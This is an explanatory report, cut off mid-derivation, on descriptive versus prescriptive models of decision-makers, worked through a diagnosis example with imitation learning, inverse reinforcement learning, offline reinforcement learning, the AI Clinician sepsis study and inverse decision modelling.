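# Descriptive and prescriptive models of agent behaviour

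## What is the difference between describing how an agent decides and prescribing how it should?

Decision analysis, psychology, economics and machine learning all build models of agents, meaning people, organisations, robots or computer programs that take in information and choose what to do. Models that explain how an agent actually decides are usually called *descriptive*, and models that make or recommend decisions are usually called *prescriptive*, though researchers disagree about where to draw the line. Both kinds are often built from a record of what an agent saw and did.

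Suppose a doctor has to decide whether patients have a certain disease, and her records list the tests she ordered for each patient, the results and her final diagnosis. A hospital could use these records to study at least four questions: what she will do with the next patient, how a trainee or a program could do as well as she does, what would be best for the patients regardless of what she does, and why she decides as she does. A good answer to one of these questions can be useless for another. A program might predict her next test order perfectly without anyone learning why she orders it, and a program that copies her will also copy any bad habits she has. Even a perfect explanation of a bad habit would not by itself improve her patients' care.

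### A patient who may be ill

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) sets out much of it for a robot that sometimes overshoots a turn and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. A doctor with an unreliable test is in a similar position, and *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) uses a diagnosis problem small enough to work by hand. A patient is equally likely to be ill or healthy. The doctor can test, or stop and declare a diagnosis. The test is right 70% of the time, for ill and healthy patients alike. Testing subtracts 1 from the doctor's reward, a correct diagnosis adds 10, and a wrong one subtracts 36.

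The *state* is everything about the world that matters to the outcome, which here is only whether the patient is ill. An *action* is something the agent can do: test, declare "ill" or declare "healthy". A *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each state, and is the usual formal way to represent what an agent wants. The numbers here are −1, 10 and −36, which Jarrett and colleagues chose as a standard for judging decisions. These numbers are not a finding about any real doctor.

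A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Kaelbling and colleagues mostly work with policies that give a single action for each situation, which is enough for steering a robot. A model of a person needs the probabilities, because a person does not always act the same way in the same situation.

Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. A *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so with the value 0.95 that Jarrett and colleagues use, a correct diagnosis worth 10 now is worth 9.5 one test later. The same arithmetic fits an agent that cares equally about all its rewards but faces a 5% chance, at every step, that the whole business ends. The value of a policy $\pi$ is then the discounted reward it earns on average,

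$$V_\pi = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$. The best policy is the one with the highest value.

The doctor cannot look up the state. She has only the test results, any of which may mislead her, and she has to combine them over time. Researchers call this condition *partial observability*. Her *belief* is the probability she gives to each state. If she computes it properly, it holds everything in the patient's history that bears on the present state, so she can forget the history and let her policy depend on the belief alone. Bayes' rule does the computing. If $b$ is her belief that the patient is ill, a positive test changes it to

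$$b' = \frac{0.7\,b}{0.7\,b + 0.3\,(1-b)}.$$

The numerator is the chance that the patient is ill and tests positive. The denominator adds the chance that a healthy patient tests positive by mistake. The general formula also allows the state to change between steps, but this patient's state stays the same. Starting from 0.5, one positive test gives 0.35/0.50, or 0.70. A second gives 0.49/0.58, about 0.84, and a third raises the belief to 0.93. A negative result cancels a positive one, so the belief depends only on the difference between the number of positive and negative results.

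| Positive tests in a row | Belief that the patient is ill | Average reward for declaring "ill" now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −13.0 |
| 1 | 0.70 | −3.8 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 6.6 |

The last column is $10b - 36(1-b)$, which crosses zero at a belief of about 0.78. A doctor who declares after one positive test therefore loses on average. After two she gains on average, but another test, followed by the best decisions from there on, is worth slightly more, about 3.2 against 2.9 for declaring at once. After three positives, declaring is worth more, 6.6 against 5.4 for another test. So the best policy for these numbers is to keep testing until one kind of result outnumbers the other by three.

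*Demonstrations*, the recorded sequences from which an algorithm learns, contain what the doctor observed and did. They don't include her beliefs or her reward function, and often the patient's true state is missing too. In *Explaining by Imitating*, Hüyük, Tekin and colleagues (2023) model the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease and update beliefs by the same rule as Kaelbling and colleagues. The robot has to act on its probabilities, so they ought to be right. Hüyük and colleagues instead estimate the doctor's own probabilities from her behaviour and allow them to be wrong.

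### Ideal, actual and advised

Researchers studying human judgment had already encountered this gap between the right probabilities and a person's own probabilities. They used to distinguish only between "ought" and "is". Bell, Raiffa and Tversky (1988), in *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making*, added a third category because neither covered the work of helping real people choose better. Normative analysis works out how an ideally rational agent would choose, usually from axioms. Descriptive analysis asks how and why people think and act as they do. Prescriptive analysis tries to improve the decisions of particular people, given their attention spans and anxieties.

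Normative, descriptive and prescriptive models have to meet different standards. A normative model has to be an acceptable idealisation of rational choice, a descriptive model has to match the choices that people make, and a prescriptive model has to help somebody decide better. Evidence against one kind of model may therefore not count against another. If most people break an axiom, the axiom fails as a description, but that alone does not make it a bad ideal.

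An experiment by McNeil and colleagues, which Bell and colleagues discuss at length, shows how the three differ. The subjects were 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians, who all had to imagine that they had lung cancer. Out of 100 people, treatment A kills 10 during the treatment and leaves 38 alive after five years. Treatment B kills nobody during the treatment but leaves only 26 alive after five years. The share of subjects who preferred B was 37% when the results were given as numbers of survivors and 61% when the same results were given as numbers of deaths.

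Under normative theory, the choice should not change between the two versions, because they carry the same information. Descriptive research has to explain why it does. The prescriptive problem is which figures to show an actual patient, and neither the norm nor the psychology settles that. The norm rules out the reversal but does not determine which of the two choices to keep. When the experimenters pointed out people's own inconsistency to them, most were inclined to change something but were unsure what. Presenting survival and death figures together is not neutral either, since it produced answers much closer to those of the people who saw only deaths.

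Bell and colleagues admit that this sort of advice is a craft, and a slightly suspect one. They imagine a Mr Johnson who cannot choose between A and C. His adviser invents an option B, such that Johnson comfortably prefers A to B and B to C, and then appeals to transitivity, the axiom that anyone with those two preferences should also prefer A to C. This may help Johnson find out what he wants, but the adviser may also be talking him into A. A careful adviser would check whether some other invented option could lead him just as comfortably to C. Bell and colleagues think that people usually don't have the tidy preferences the mathematics assumes until adviser and client build them together.

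The three kinds of analysis have a natural order of use. Baron, who was among those who arrived at the division independently in the 1980s, describes this order as the ideal plan of his field in *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making* (2012). Researchers start with a norm and look for biases, which are systematic departures from it. They use psychology to find the cause, then design a remedy. For instance, people tend to stay with a default option even when another is as good or better, so an employer can make a diversified portfolio the default retirement plan. In practice, the steps feed back into one another.

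Baron also explains why the three have to stay distinct. Someone who assumes people are rational and derives norms from their choices will conclude that they are rational and need no help. Someone who prescribes without describing may try to fix what already works. Baron's example is the many creativity programmes that taught "thinking outside the box" although the evidence indicated that a lack of it was not a common problem. Someone who gives people the norm itself as advice may leave them worse off, because the time they spend calculating can outweigh the benefit of a better decision.

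The worry about deriving norms from behaviour also applies to machine learning. Jarrett and colleagues complain that most methods for learning from demonstrations assume an ideal or nearly ideal demonstrator, which rules out the shortcomings an adviser would want to find. Like the decision analysts, they first set a standard for good decisions, then describe how existing decisions compare with it, and only then try to improve them.

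### One word, several uses

Despite agreeing on the order, sources differ on the terms. Bell and colleagues noted that some authors use "normative" and "prescriptive" interchangeably, and they offered their own definitions only for use in their chapter. *Thinking and deciding a chapter by chapter review*, on the forum LessWrong, uses "normative" for models of what thinkers should do with infinite cognitive resources and "prescriptive" for models of what they should do with limited ones.

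In machine learning, the terms change meaning again. Jarrett and colleagues call a model descriptive if it captures observed behaviour as it is. Their example is a cloned policy, which an algorithm has fitted to copy recorded actions. They call optimal behaviour normative, and keep "prescriptive" for efforts to improve people's decisions, such as medical guidelines. Chan, Curth and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inverse Online Learning*, use "prescriptive" for learning the best policy from logged data, with no human to advise. Van der Schaar co-wrote both papers, so the difference does not really reflect a dispute between schools of thought. The 2022 paper also treats imitation as either prescriptive, a route to a good policy on the unspoken assumption that the demonstrator acts well, or descriptive, a way to reason about the demonstrator's goals if people can interpret the result.

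*Inverse Online Learning* seems right that the algorithm cannot settle whether a model is descriptive or prescriptive. *Norms and Descriptions* (2008), an article about subjective expected utility theory, argues that no obvious feature of a theory makes it normative or descriptive, and that this depends on how people use it. For example, Murphy's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the agent's goal as choosing a policy that maximises the sum of expected rewards. An engineer can read this as a specification for a machine, while someone studying a doctor can read it as a hypothesis about her, which may be false. Economists move between the two readings all the time, and their perfectly rational consumers are mostly a first rough description of real ones.

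In the rest of this report, a model is descriptive if its makers built it to explain how an agent actually decides, and it succeeds if the explanation is correct and people can understand it. A model is prescriptive if its makers built it to produce or recommend actions, and it succeeds if the actions are good. If a hospital clones the doctor's policy to automate her test orders, the clone is prescriptive by this definition, even though Jarrett and colleagues would call it descriptive. If an auditor uses the same clone to find out why she orders so many tests, it is a descriptive model, though quite possibly a poor one.

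The drawback is that the same model can be called descriptive when one person uses it and prescriptive when another does. That seems acceptable, because what counts as a fault in the model also changes. If the doctor habitually declares too early, a descriptive model has to reproduce the habit, while a prescriptive model ought to leave it out.

Some models must both describe how an agent decides and prescribe how it should. Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models*, treat an expert planner as someone who minimises a perceived cost and also gains something by following certain rules of thumb. They estimate the cost and the influence of each rule from past decisions. They want to use the model to teach novices and, potentially, to run systems that perform as well as experts. On shift assignment, production planning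 and real delivery routes, including the rules gave better predictions than estimating costs alone. This is good evidence that the model reproduces experts' decisions, but showing that experts actually reason by those rules would take a different kind of evidence.

### What each method estimates

Chan and colleagues classify existing methods by their inputs and outputs, which are a better guide to the methods' purposes than their names. *Imitation learning* learns a policy that reproduces the demonstrated actions. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from behaviour, given some assumption about how the agent turns reward into action.

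| Method | Data it learns from | What it estimates | In the doctor's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | Situations and actions | The observed policy | When she tests and when she declares |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Situations and actions | The apparent reward | What she seems to be weighing up |
| Treatment-effect estimation | Situations, actions and outcomes | The true effect of an action | What difference the action makes to a patient |
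| Learning a policy from logged data | Situations, actions and outcomes | The best policy | When anyone in her place should test or declare |

The hospital's question about how to do as well as she does concerns the apparent reward. *Apprenticeship learning* aims to match the demonstrator's performance, as measured by her own unstated reward, usually by inferring that reward and then training a policy to earn as much of it as she does.

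The data column matters more than it may seem. Records of situations and actions can show what the doctor does and hint at what she is after. Unless they also show how the patients fared, nobody can learn from them whether she was right, except by assuming it. The word "apparent" needs the same care. Chan and colleagues stress that the reward an agent seems to maximise need not be the true one, and that agents act on the effects they perceive, which can differ from the effects their actions have. (Their own method, inverse online learning, tracks how those perceptions change with experience.)

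Suppose the records show that the doctor declares a diagnosis as soon as one kind of result leads by two. With enough data, imitation learning recovers that policy, even though the best policy is to wait for a lead of three. Under the assumption that she is otherwise ideal, inverse reinforcement learning infers a milder penalty for mistakes, since stopping at two would be right if a wrong diagnosis lost 26 instead of 36. But a doctor who accepts the full penalty of 36 would also stop at two if she wrongly believed that the test is right 80% of the time, because she would then think two positives make illness 94% likely. Giving her the correct accuracy figures would help, but it would not help a doctor who underestimates the harm of a wrong diagnosis.

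## How does a machine learn to act from records of behaviour?

A hospital that only wants a program to do the doctor's job often doesn't need to know why she stops at a lead of two, but it must choose how well the program should do the job. Copying her actions requires a record of situations and her actions in them. Matching her results also requires a way to simulate patients, and doing better than she does requires a record of how the patients fared.

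### Copying the actions

*Behavioural cloning* treats the record as a list of questions with answers. Each situation is a question, the demonstrator's action is the answer, and the program learns to predict one from the other. The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i).$$

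Here $n$ is the number of recorded runs, $T$ is the number of steps in each, and $\Pi$ is the set of policies that the designer allows. When there are only a few possible situations, the solution can be found by counting. If the doctor faced a lead of one 200 times and ordered another test 190 times, the clone orders another test with probability 0.95. Camera images never repeat exactly, so a cloned robot policy is usually a neural network that has to generalise from similar images. In both cases, the clone must receive the information that the demonstrator acted on, so a clone that receives only the latest test result cannot copy a rule about leads.

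The designer also has to choose the objective carefully. Suppose half the drivers in a record swerve left round a fallen tree and half swerve right. A program that minimises squared error will average the two and steer into the tree. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, reports an insertion task with a tolerance of 1 mm in which squared-error cloning succeeded 6.7% of the time and a method that can represent several distinct answers succeeded 83.3%.

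Cloning needs no reward function and no simulator, which explains much of its popularity. The easiest way to score a clone is to count how often it predicts the actions in records it has not seen, but a clone can score very well and still perform badly. Those records contain situations that the demonstrator reached, whereas a clone that is acting on its own has to handle the situations its mistakes lead to. For example, if a driver never drifts towards the kerb, the records contain no examples of steering back. Researchers call this mismatch *covariate shift*, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) still lists it among the main obstacles to trusting cloned robots.

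Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad the damage can get. Let $\varepsilon$ be the clone's chance of departing from the expert's action in situations that the expert reaches, and let every step cost between 0 and 1. If $J$ is the total expected cost over $T$ steps, then

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy. For an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, the last term is $100^2 \times 0.01 = 100$. But no policy can cost more than 100 over 100 steps, so the bound guarantees nothing.

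The square appears because there are $T$ chances to make a mistake and each mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps. If the first mistake ruins every step after it, as on a tightrope, a clone with a 1% error rate would take about 37 bad steps out of 100 on average, compared with one if each mistake affected only its own step.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The clone acts, and the expert labels each situation it reached with the action she would have taken. The program then adds these labels to the data and retrains the clone. After several rounds, the data include the situations that the clone's mistakes lead to. The bound becomes $J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in situations the clone reaches, and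 $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With $u$ around 1 and the same 1% error rate, the extra cost is at most about 1 instead of 100.

This depends on the learner being able to recover from a mistake. An unnecessary test adds a penalty of 1 and the doctor can carry on, but a wrong declaration ends the case, so she can't correct it later. When one mistake can ruin the whole run, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than plain cloning's.

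DAgger also needs an expert to keep answering questions, so it doesn't learn from a record alone. Newer systems try to ask the expert for less help. *Physical AI* describes robots that request help only in situations that look unfamiliar or risky, and others whose operators take over when they expect a problem. One system, HIL-SERL, combined 20 to 30 initial demonstrations with human interventions and a reward for success. Its average success rate was 100%, compared with 49.7% for imitation alone. It is hard to tell how much of that gain came from the corrections and how much from the reward.

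### Is cloning really that fragile?

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that much of the pessimism about cloning comes from how earlier researchers analysed it. The older argument bounds the error at a typical step, then scales it up to the whole run. Foster and colleagues instead bound the chance that a whole run of the clone differs from one of the expert, and for clones trained by maximum likelihood this bound need not grow with the length of the run. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and $\Pi$ contains her policy and applies one rule at every step, the performance gap between clone and expert grows in proportion to $T$ rather than $T^2$. Under those conditions, consulting the expert live does not improve the result in general. In their experiments, clones of a simulated walking robot and an Atari player did no worse,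 relative to the expert, on longer runs.

Those conditions often fail. Foster and colleagues prove that quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable when the expert acts partly at random. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that when learners saw less than their expert did, the losses from cloning depended strongly on the length of the run. It suggests that the main cause may be a set of policies that cannot represent the expert, more than a shortage of data. In medicine, learners probably see less than the expert as a rule, because they have only the chart of a patient the doctor saw in person.

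Continuous actions, such as steering angles, are even harder to imitate. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in smooth and stable systems. The error grows at most polynomially when actions are discrete, such as testing or declaring.

Robot builders often respond with *action chunking*, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time. One popular explanation is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to build up. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) shows that this explanation is incomplete, because a policy that still decides at every step, but from older observations, reduces compounding error by exactly as much. In the experiments of *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), the best number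 of actions to commit to depended more on whether the expert had reacted only to the current state than on compounding errors. For experts who had, compounding errors strongly affected the result only with 100 demonstrations, the smallest number tried. So the quadratic bound is correct as a worst case but doesn't reliably predict what a particular clone will do.

Even a perfect clone performs only as well as the expert it copies. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey of recent methods, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) stress that imitation is not generally meant to beat the expert. It has other benefits. For example, when the expert is a slow algorithm, a trained network can give similar answers much faster and on larger problems.

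### Matching the results

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to learn from an expert without copying the expert's actions or writing down a reward function by hand. Copying actions makes little sense on a motorway, where the traffic is different every time. A reward function is hard to write down because people who drive well cannot say exactly how they trade speed against distance from other cars. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known *features*, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, with unknown weights $w$. One feature might record whether the car has just collided and another whether it is in the middle lane.

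The *feature expectations* of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that it collects on average:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big].$$

Because the reward is a weighted sum, the value of the policy is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. For the doctor, the features could be the number of tests, correct diagnoses and wrong diagnoses. Without discounting, if she stops at a lead of two, she averages 3.4 tests, 0.84 correct diagnoses and 0.16 wrong ones per patient. A program with the same three averages earns the same reward on average as she does, whatever weights she gives the features.

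The general proof is hardly longer. If a policy $\tilde\pi$ has feature expectations within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, and the weight vector has length at most 1, then

$$|w \cdot \mu(\tilde\pi) - w \cdot \mu(\pi_E)| \le \|w\|\,\|\mu(\tilde\pi) - \mu(\pi_E)\| \le \varepsilon.$$

This holds for every such $w$, including the expert's true weights, which are unknown. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm searches for such a policy as follows.

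1. Start with any policy and estimate its feature expectations by simulation.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is at most $\varepsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

When learning ends, the program can begin each run by choosing a policy at random from its list. With the right probabilities, the mixture's feature expectations come within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's. The number of demonstrations needed to guarantee this depends on the number of features, not the number of states. But the designer has to know the right features and needs a simulator or a model of how actions change the world.

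The algorithm uses the inferred weights in step 2 only to find the next policy, and Abbeel and Ng say that it may never recover the expert's own. It does not need to, which is fortunate because many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. The hospital therefore need not know whether the doctor underrates the harm of mistakes or overrates her test. By the standard of −1, 10 and −36, her policy and a program that matches it would each earn about −0.6 per patient without discounting, while waiting for a lead of three would earn 0.2.

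According to *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012), the guarantee also holds only if the algorithm scales the features in the same way as the true reward does. In the paper's counterexample, the feature expectations stay within $\varepsilon$, but the learner's performance relative to the expert's can be arbitrarily bad. The doctor's weights have a length of about 37, so if they are shrunk to length 1, a tolerance of 0.05 corresponds to almost 1.9 points of her actual reward. This is more than twice the gap between her and the ideal doctor.

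### When the surroundings change

One reason to find the true reward, even if matching results does not require it, is that a reward can remain useful in surroundings where a copied policy fails. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns from an expert's routes how to cross a city quickly. If the robot clones the expert, it learns to turn right at a particular junction, which does not help it at junctions the expert never visited. A robot that has learned to prefer roads with high speed limits and few stop signs can plan a route through streets it has never seen. Chan and colleagues similarly describe an inferred reward as a compact summary of a policy, and one that is easier to reuse when the environment changes.

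Suppose an ideal doctor waits for a lead of three, and the hospital then buys a test that is right 95% of the time instead of 70%. A clone of the doctor still waits for three, but a program that has her reward function and the new accuracy can calculate that a lead of two is now enough, because declaring then is worth 9.9 and another test is worth 8.4.

But a program given the wrong reward can do worse than a plain clone of the doctor. Suppose she stops at a lead of two because she overrates the old test, and an algorithm that assumes she is ideal infers a penalty of 26 instead of the real 36. A program given that reward and the new test will declare after a single result. Under the real penalty it should still wait for a lead of two, as the clone would.

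### Learning from outcomes

To beat the demonstrator, a program needs evidence about what worked. *Offline reinforcement learning* looks for the best policy in a fixed log of situations, actions and outcomes, without trying anything new. Many methods estimate the value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards, by fitting

$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

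to the logged steps, where $r$ is the reward that followed and $s'$ the next state. If some doctors in the log declare at a lead of two and others test again, the program can compare the results and choose what worked better. It can also combine one doctor's good habits with another's, and so arrive at a policy that nobody in the log followed. In this example it would need a lot of patients. Testing again is worth only about 0.4 more than declaring, while a correct and a wrong diagnosis differ by 46, so chance would hide the difference in anything less than tens of thousands of cases.

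Rare actions are a worse problem. Suppose the log contains only five patients whose doctor declared "ill" after a single positive test. With probability $0.7^5$, or about one in six, all five were ill. In that case the estimated value of declaring is 10, although the true average is −3.8. The maximum in the formula makes the error worse because it selects the action with the highest estimate, and actions with few examples are the most likely to look best by luck.

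Gammelli and colleagues describe a simpler approach, which is to clone only the runs with the highest total reward. This can work well when luck plays little part. In the doctor's records, however, the highest total is 10, which comes from correct diagnoses made without any test, so cloning those runs would teach the program to guess.

*Physical AI* describes several safeguards, including conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions that the log does not contain. Another method learns values without evaluating unseen actions. Too much caution keeps the program close to what the demonstrators did, but with too little it can choose actions whose estimated value is high only by chance. According to the survey, none of these methods creates evidence about outcomes that the data lack. If a robot's log contains no successful attempt to insert a cup, more failed attempts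 may not show how to do it.

Evaluating the learned policy is a separate problem. Engineers can test a robot's new policy on a bench, but a hospital cannot responsibly try an unproven policy on patients just to measure its value. The hospital has to estimate that value from records of patients whom doctors treated under a different policy.

### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Treatments include intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and doctors disagree a good deal about doses. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used offline reinforcement learning to recommend doses. They trained their system, the AI Clinician, on records from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one American teaching hospital and tested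 it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals.

Komorowski and colleagues described each patient by 48 variables in four-hour steps, for up to 72 hours, and grouped similar measurements into a finite set of states. Five dose levels for each of the two treatments gave 25 possible actions. The program received a reward if the patient survived for 90 days and a penalty otherwise. They built 500 versions of the program and chose the one with the best lower confidence bound on its estimated value.

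On a scale from −100 to 100, the doctors' policy had an estimated median value of 56.9 in the test hospitals, and the AI Clinician's policy had one of 84.5. On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Under its policy, patients would have received vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones, and rose as the difference between the doses increased.

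If death counts as −100 and survival as 100, then ignoring discounting, a value of 56.9 corresponds to about 22% of patients dying and 84.5 to about 8%. A treatment that cut deaths by well over half would be extraordinary. Komorowski and colleagues note that 10 to 15 years of attempts to develop new treatments had failed to reduce mortality.

The estimate came from *weighted importance sampling*, which gives each patient's outcome a weight

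$$\rho = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

and averages the weighted outcomes. Patients whose doctors happened to do what the program would have done count heavily, and the others count for little or nothing. Over 72 hours there are 18 decisions. If doctors and program agreed on half of them, independently each time, only one record in about 260,000 would agree throughout, and the test set has fewer than 80,000. Real agreement comes in runs, since a stable patient may need no vasopressor all day, so the true position is better than that. Still, a small and unusual group of patients can end up deciding the result, and having 79,073 admissions in the database does not prevent it.

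The link between dose gaps and deaths may reflect how sick the patients were. Doctors may depart from the usual doses because a patient is getting worse in ways that the 48 variables miss, and those patients would die more often even if the recommended doses had no advantage. Komorowski and colleagues also acknowledge that some laboratory values in the data would not have reached the doctors in time to guide their decisions.

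Jeter et al. (2019) challenged the study soon after it appeared, in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They complained that the complexity of machine learning in healthcare and the size of its data sets had let many researchers work with relatively little oversight. After several reviews of the work, the original team described its methods in more detail in *Understanding the artificial intelligence clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. More detail can expose errors in the analysis, but both databases still lack patients who received the program's doses for reasons unconnected with how ill they were. A randomised trial would supply such patients, and the 2018 paper had already called for clinical trials.

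## How does a model infer the goals, beliefs and limits behind behaviour?

To explain why the doctor stops at a lead of two, we have to infer the goals, beliefs and limits that could have produced her actions. This requires a theory of how these lead to actions, and a way to invert that theory. Jarrett and colleagues combine both in one framework, inverse decision modelling, which includes most of the older methods as special cases.

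### Planners and inverse planners

The theory is a *planner*, $F$, that takes a description of an agent, $\theta$, and returns the behaviour such an agent would produce in a given setting. The description can contain a reward function, a discount factor, a belief about how accurate the test is, or anything else that affects what the agent does. Behaviour here means a probability for every possible sequence of observations and actions, so it includes what the doctor would do with patients she never met.

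Inside the planner, a *recognition policy* turns observations into beliefs and a *decision policy* turns beliefs into actions. Most earlier work assumed that agents form beliefs by applying Bayes' rule to the correct probabilities, and looked for mistakes only in their actions. A model with a separate recognition policy can also represent mistakes in forming beliefs, such as when a doctor misreads test results and then acts sensibly on the mistaken belief.

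The investigator divides $\theta$ into two parts. The normative part, $\theta_{\text{norm}}$, contains everything that the investigator fixes in advance, or "clamps". The descriptive part, $\theta_{\text{desc}}$, contains what the investigator wants to learn from the data. An *inverse planner* $G$ takes the observed behaviour $\phi_{\text{demo}}$ and the clamped values, and searches for the descriptive values that bring the planner's output closest to that behaviour:

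$$G(\phi_{\text{demo}}, \theta_{\text{norm}}) = \arg\min_{\theta_{\text{desc}}} \; \text{distance}\big(\phi_{\text{demo}},\, F(\theta_{\text{norm}}, \theta_{\text{desc}})\big).$$

There are many ways to measure the distance between recorded behaviour and the behaviour a model produces. In their example, Jarrett and colleagues choose the parameter values that make the recorded actions most probable. Any method has to fix some part of the planner or its parameters in advance, because nobody can infer anything useful from behaviour when both are completely open.

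Running $G$ and then $F$ gives a new set of behaviour, $\phi_{\text{imit}}$, which Jarrett and colleagues call the *projection* of the original. It is the closest match to the doctor's behaviour that the chosen parameters can express. Suppose she orders an extra test whenever she is on a night shift, and $\theta$ contains nothing about shifts. The projected doctor then orders extra tests at random, at about the real doctor's average rate. If the projection differs a lot from the original, the inferred parameters describe the doctor poorly, so investigators have to check the fit before interpreting them.

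In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, $\theta_{\text{desc}}$ contains only the reward. The investigator fixes everything else, usually by assuming correct beliefs and perfect or slightly noisy planning. Only the reward can vary, so any oddity in the doctor's behaviour has to be explained by what she wants. Behavioural cloning fits the same scheme, with a neural network's weights as $\theta_{\text{desc}}$. Such a model can express nearly any behaviour, so its projection can be very close, but the weights don't correspond to goals or beliefs that a person could discuss with the doctor.

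### Holding the reward fixed

A hospital often has a fair idea of what its doctors should be aiming for. It can estimate how bad a wrong diagnosis is, hold that estimate fixed in the model, and then infer how far, and in what way, a doctor's decisions depart from what that aim requires. She might be inconsistent, or she might trust the test too much.

Investigators fix a reward for two different reasons. One is that they know what the agent wants. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) uses tennis to show how a known reward makes it possible to infer beliefs. A server presumably wants to win the game, so the reward is 1 for winning it and 0 for losing it. Given that reward and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, investigators can infer from professionals' serves how the players think each serve direction affects their chances. The underlying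 research, *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2025), calculated the best serving strategy for each player and found that it would significantly raise the chance of winning for most elite servers.

The other reason is to set a standard, as Jarrett and colleagues do with their penalty of 36, whether or not the doctor agrees with it. This changes what the inferred parameters mean. If the tennis player wants to win, an estimate of his beliefs about his serves could be literally true. If the doctor privately puts the penalty at 26, a model clamped at 36 will still yield some "bias" that accounts for her early diagnoses. That bias may be a fair measure of how far she is from the hospital's standard, but it would be a mistake to tell her she has misjudged the test.

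### An agent with limited capacity

The agent that Jarrett and colleagues build to show what the framework can do has *bounded rationality*, meaning that it pursues a goal with imperfect knowledge and a limited capacity to process information. They represent the limits as costs, and call the problem of inferring them from behaviour *inverse bounded rational control*. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \alpha\, I_{\text{action}} - \beta\, I_{\text{model}} - \eta\, I_{\text{belief}}.$$

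Each $I$ is an average *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, $D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$, which is zero when the distributions $p$ and $q$ are the same and grows as they differ more. $I_{\text{action}}$ compares the agent's choices with a default policy, such as standard clinical guidelines. $I_{\text{model}}$ compares the agent's model of how the world works with a neutral model based on the available evidence. $I_{\text{belief}}$ measures how surprising the agent's successive beliefs are, relative to a prior over beliefs. The multipliers $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\eta$ set how heavily these departures are penalised.

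Jarrett and colleagues define an agent's flexibility as $1/\alpha$, its optimism as $1/\beta$ and its adaptivity as $1/\eta$, so a doctor with a high $\alpha$ is inflexible.

| Price | Trait | If the price is close to zero | If the price is very high |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | Flexibility of action | Takes the best action every time | Follows the default policy whatever the stakes |
| $\beta$ | Optimism of beliefs | Believes whatever makes her prospects look best | Keeps to the neutral picture |
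| $\eta$ | Adaptivity to surprise | Revises her beliefs freely | Avoids evidence that might surprise her |

For actions, the solution is a short formula. Let $Q(b,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ with belief $b$, and let $\tilde\pi(a)$ be the default probability of that action. At each belief the agent chooses probabilities that maximise $\sum_a \pi(a)Q(b,a) - \alpha\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tilde\pi(a)}$. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities summing to 1, gives

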